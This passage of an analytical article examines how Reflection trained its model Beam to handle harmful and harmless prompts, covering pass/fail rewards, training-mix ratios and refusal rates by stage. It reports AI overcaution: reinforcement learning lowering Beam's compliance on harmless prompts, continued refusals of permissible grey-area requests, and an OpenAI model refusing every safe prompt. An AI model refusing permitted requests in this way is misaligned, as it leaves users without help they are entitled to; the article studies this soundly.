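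Reinforcement learning used a pass or fail reward. On a harmful prompt, the policy passes if it refuses or pivots, which means helping with a different goal, such as preventing the harm. It fails if it answers. On a harmless prompt, answering passes, while refusing or pivoting fails. The pass rule treats answers to a plainly harmful prompt quite differently from OpenAI's two methods:

| Answer to a plainly harmful prompt | Rule-based rewards | Safe completions | Beam |
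|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | Highest | Low, because it helps little | Pass |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | Lower, because of the added content | High | Pass |
| General answer without dangerous detail | Lower | High if the policy allows it | Fail |
| Answer with dangerous detail | Lowest | Zero or close to it | Fail |

In Reflection's related safety tests, answering a harmful prompt counts as a failure even if the answer withholds the harmful details. If the training judge applied the same definition, these tasks would not have rewarded Beam for the high-level answers that OpenAI encourages. They would also have rewarded a pivot and a bare refusal equally, since both pass. Such a simple rule makes judging easier, but a wrong label on a prompt reverses the reward.

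Reflection gave the judge more context than the prompt alone. For multi-turn conversations, it added the earlier turns, because a harmless-looking last question may complete a harmful request. For jailbreaks, it added the plain request, because the attacker may have encoded it or hidden it among innocent questions. For tasks with tools, it added the unsafe action that the model should avoid.

Before reinforcement learning, Reflection removed the safety tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably. Such tasks give GRPO mostly uniform groups and waste computation. Reflection also worked out how quickly GRPO changes a behaviour that appears in only some of the rollouts:

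$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of rollouts with the behaviour, and $L$ is its log-odds, $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. $g$ is the behaviour's advantage over its alternatives, in standard deviations of the group's rewards, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. With the same $g$, a behaviour found in half of the rollouts changes about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. A model that almost never refuses a certain jailbreak will therefore learn to refuse it slowly, even if the reward strongly favours refusing.

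After fitting the constant on one run, Reflection used a related equation to predict the gain in reward across 318 runs. Its predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. These runs covered several goals besides safety, so the correlation doesn't show how well the equation predicts refusals.

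### Why 1:5 is less extreme than it looks

Beam's safety tasks contained one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones. At 83% harmful, this is near the top of the range that Kim and colleagues tried with TARS, where models refused the most safe prompts. But their prompts made up the whole run. Beam's safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, so harmful safety tasks accounted for

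$$0.05\times\frac{5}{6}\approx 4.2\%$$

of the mix and harmless ones for about 0.8%. The remaining 95% trained other abilities. The agentic expert had its own, separate run, so harmful tasks were a still smaller part of all the reinforcement learning behind Beam.

Refusing usually earned nothing in the other tasks. In one set, the policy had to follow instructions attached to real users' requests, and a judge checked that it had addressed the request. In another, the policy answered general questions, and a reward model compared each answer with one from another model. Reflection multiplied this reward by a factor that penalised withholding content, including by refusing without good reason or asking for clarification instead of answering. A second factor penalised unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions. Reflection introduced both factors because training on tool use had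 taught the model to ask too many questions in other tasks.

The helpfulness reward also included a linear penalty on answer length, to offset the reward model's preference for long answers. On its own, this penalty would favour short refusals, but here a needless refusal would also lose the comparison and be penalised for withholding content. Reflection applied these terms to ordinary questions and did not describe a length term in the safety reward.

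About 3% of the training mix taught the model to admit when it didn't know a fact. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Reflection was concerned that this could lead to over-refusal in other tasks. To reduce the risk, it also gave hedged answers 0.5, the same as declining outright, so that the model could still offer a tentative answer when another task required one.

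The filter makes the 1:5 ratio harder to interpret. If Reflection set the ratio before removing the tasks the model already handled, the policy may have trained on a quite different ratio. If it set the ratio afterwards, nearly all the harmful tasks were ones the model still sometimes failed, so they would have had more influence than the same number of random harmful prompts. Reflection reports no run with another ratio, so there is no evidence that 1:5 is better than, say, 1:1.

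### Reinforcement learning made Beam more cautious

The other 95% of the mix did not prevent over-refusal on sensitive topics. In Reflection's own conversational tests, reinforcement learning raised the alignment teacher's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 8.3% and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The final stage, in which one model learned from both experts, then changed the two rates by −4.4% and +9.9%. These are relative changes, so they don't translate directly into percentage points. The final model refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful prompts and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. If the changes compound and all refer to this version of the test, the earlier rates were roughly these:

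| Stage | Harmful prompts refused or redirected (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.0 | 74.2 |
| After distillation (reported) | 88.9 | 81.5 |

By these estimates, the two stages together led the model to refuse about three more harmful prompts per hundred and answer about one fewer harmless prompt per hundred. Most of the caution added by reinforcement learning then disappeared. Reflection saw the same pattern in several rounds of development.

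Distillation made the model less cautious, which is odd because the alignment teacher supervised all the safety tasks in that stage. The new model wrote the rollouts and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, without any reward. One possible reason is that the new model had its own supervised fine-tuning first and never fully matched the teacher. Another is that the distillation loss averages over all tokens, so short refusals contribute little compared with long solutions to programming problems. (In the alignment teacher's fine-tuning data, safety examples made up 1.6% of the examples but only 0.2% of the tokens.) Training on the agentic expert's tasks could also have weakened refusals through the shared parameters. Reflection doesn't test these explanations.

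The tests show where the over-refusal remained. Reflection had people write 100 conversations for each of 15 categories of harm and sort the requests into four levels:

| Request | Desired response | Beam gave it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7 |
| Grey area, permissible | Answer | 70.8 |
| Grey area, harmful | Refuse or pivot | 83.4 |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or pivot | 94.7 |

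On 100,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, Beam refused 2.3% and pivoted on another 1.1%, within the range of the other open models tested. Some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. Beam's over-refusal is therefore largely confined to sensitive subjects. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, refusals spread between similar prompts, so one would expect this pattern from a run with plenty of ordinary tasks and few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The obvious remedy to try is adding more borderline prompts.

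A larger model may help too. In an early round, Reflection replaced an alignment teacher of 100 billion parameters with one of 501 billion, using the same data and recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms on a preliminary version of the tests, while the pass rate on harmful prompts fell by 3.1%. Both rates moved towards compliance, so the larger model was partly just less cautious. Over-refusal fell much more than the pass rate, but without the starting rates we can't convert either change into a number of prompts. The result fits Meta's experience with Llama 3, where the smaller model was harder to balance.

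### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough hardware can download Beam and measure how often it refuses, but finding out whether another ratio of prompts would have worked better requires a new training run with Reflection's judge and safety tasks, some of which Reflection bought from vendors. OpenAI released code and example data for fitting the rule weights, but its safe-completion experiments relied on private ChatGPT prompts, internal policies and models that nobody else can retrain.

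The developers also ran most of the tests themselves. Reflection checked its model, Beam, against its own safety tests throughout development and used similar pass and fail rules in training, which gave Beam an advantage over the competitors it was compared with. The judge seems sound, as it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 91.5% of 600 answers. Reflection also commissioned outside tests, but one of the testers, Gray Swan, had supplied jailbreaks for the training data. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used the same propositions to train and test their models, though human evaluators and other classifiers gave broadly similar results.

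Large training runs are too expensive to repeat many times, so the reported margins of error leave out differences between runs. Mu and colleagues averaged five late checkpoints of a PPO run, which smooths out fluctuations within that run but doesn't show how much a second run would differ. Reflection states that its confidence intervals for comparing models account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. Small differences, such as the 87% and 90% of answers rated safe in OpenAI's controlled comparison, could therefore be partly due to chance in training.

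Companies also choose which results to publish, so the unflattering ones deserve particular attention. Two examples are the OpenAI model that refused every safe prompt and the fall in Beam's compliance during reinforcement learning. Neither company had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and both results match what researchers have found in small models.
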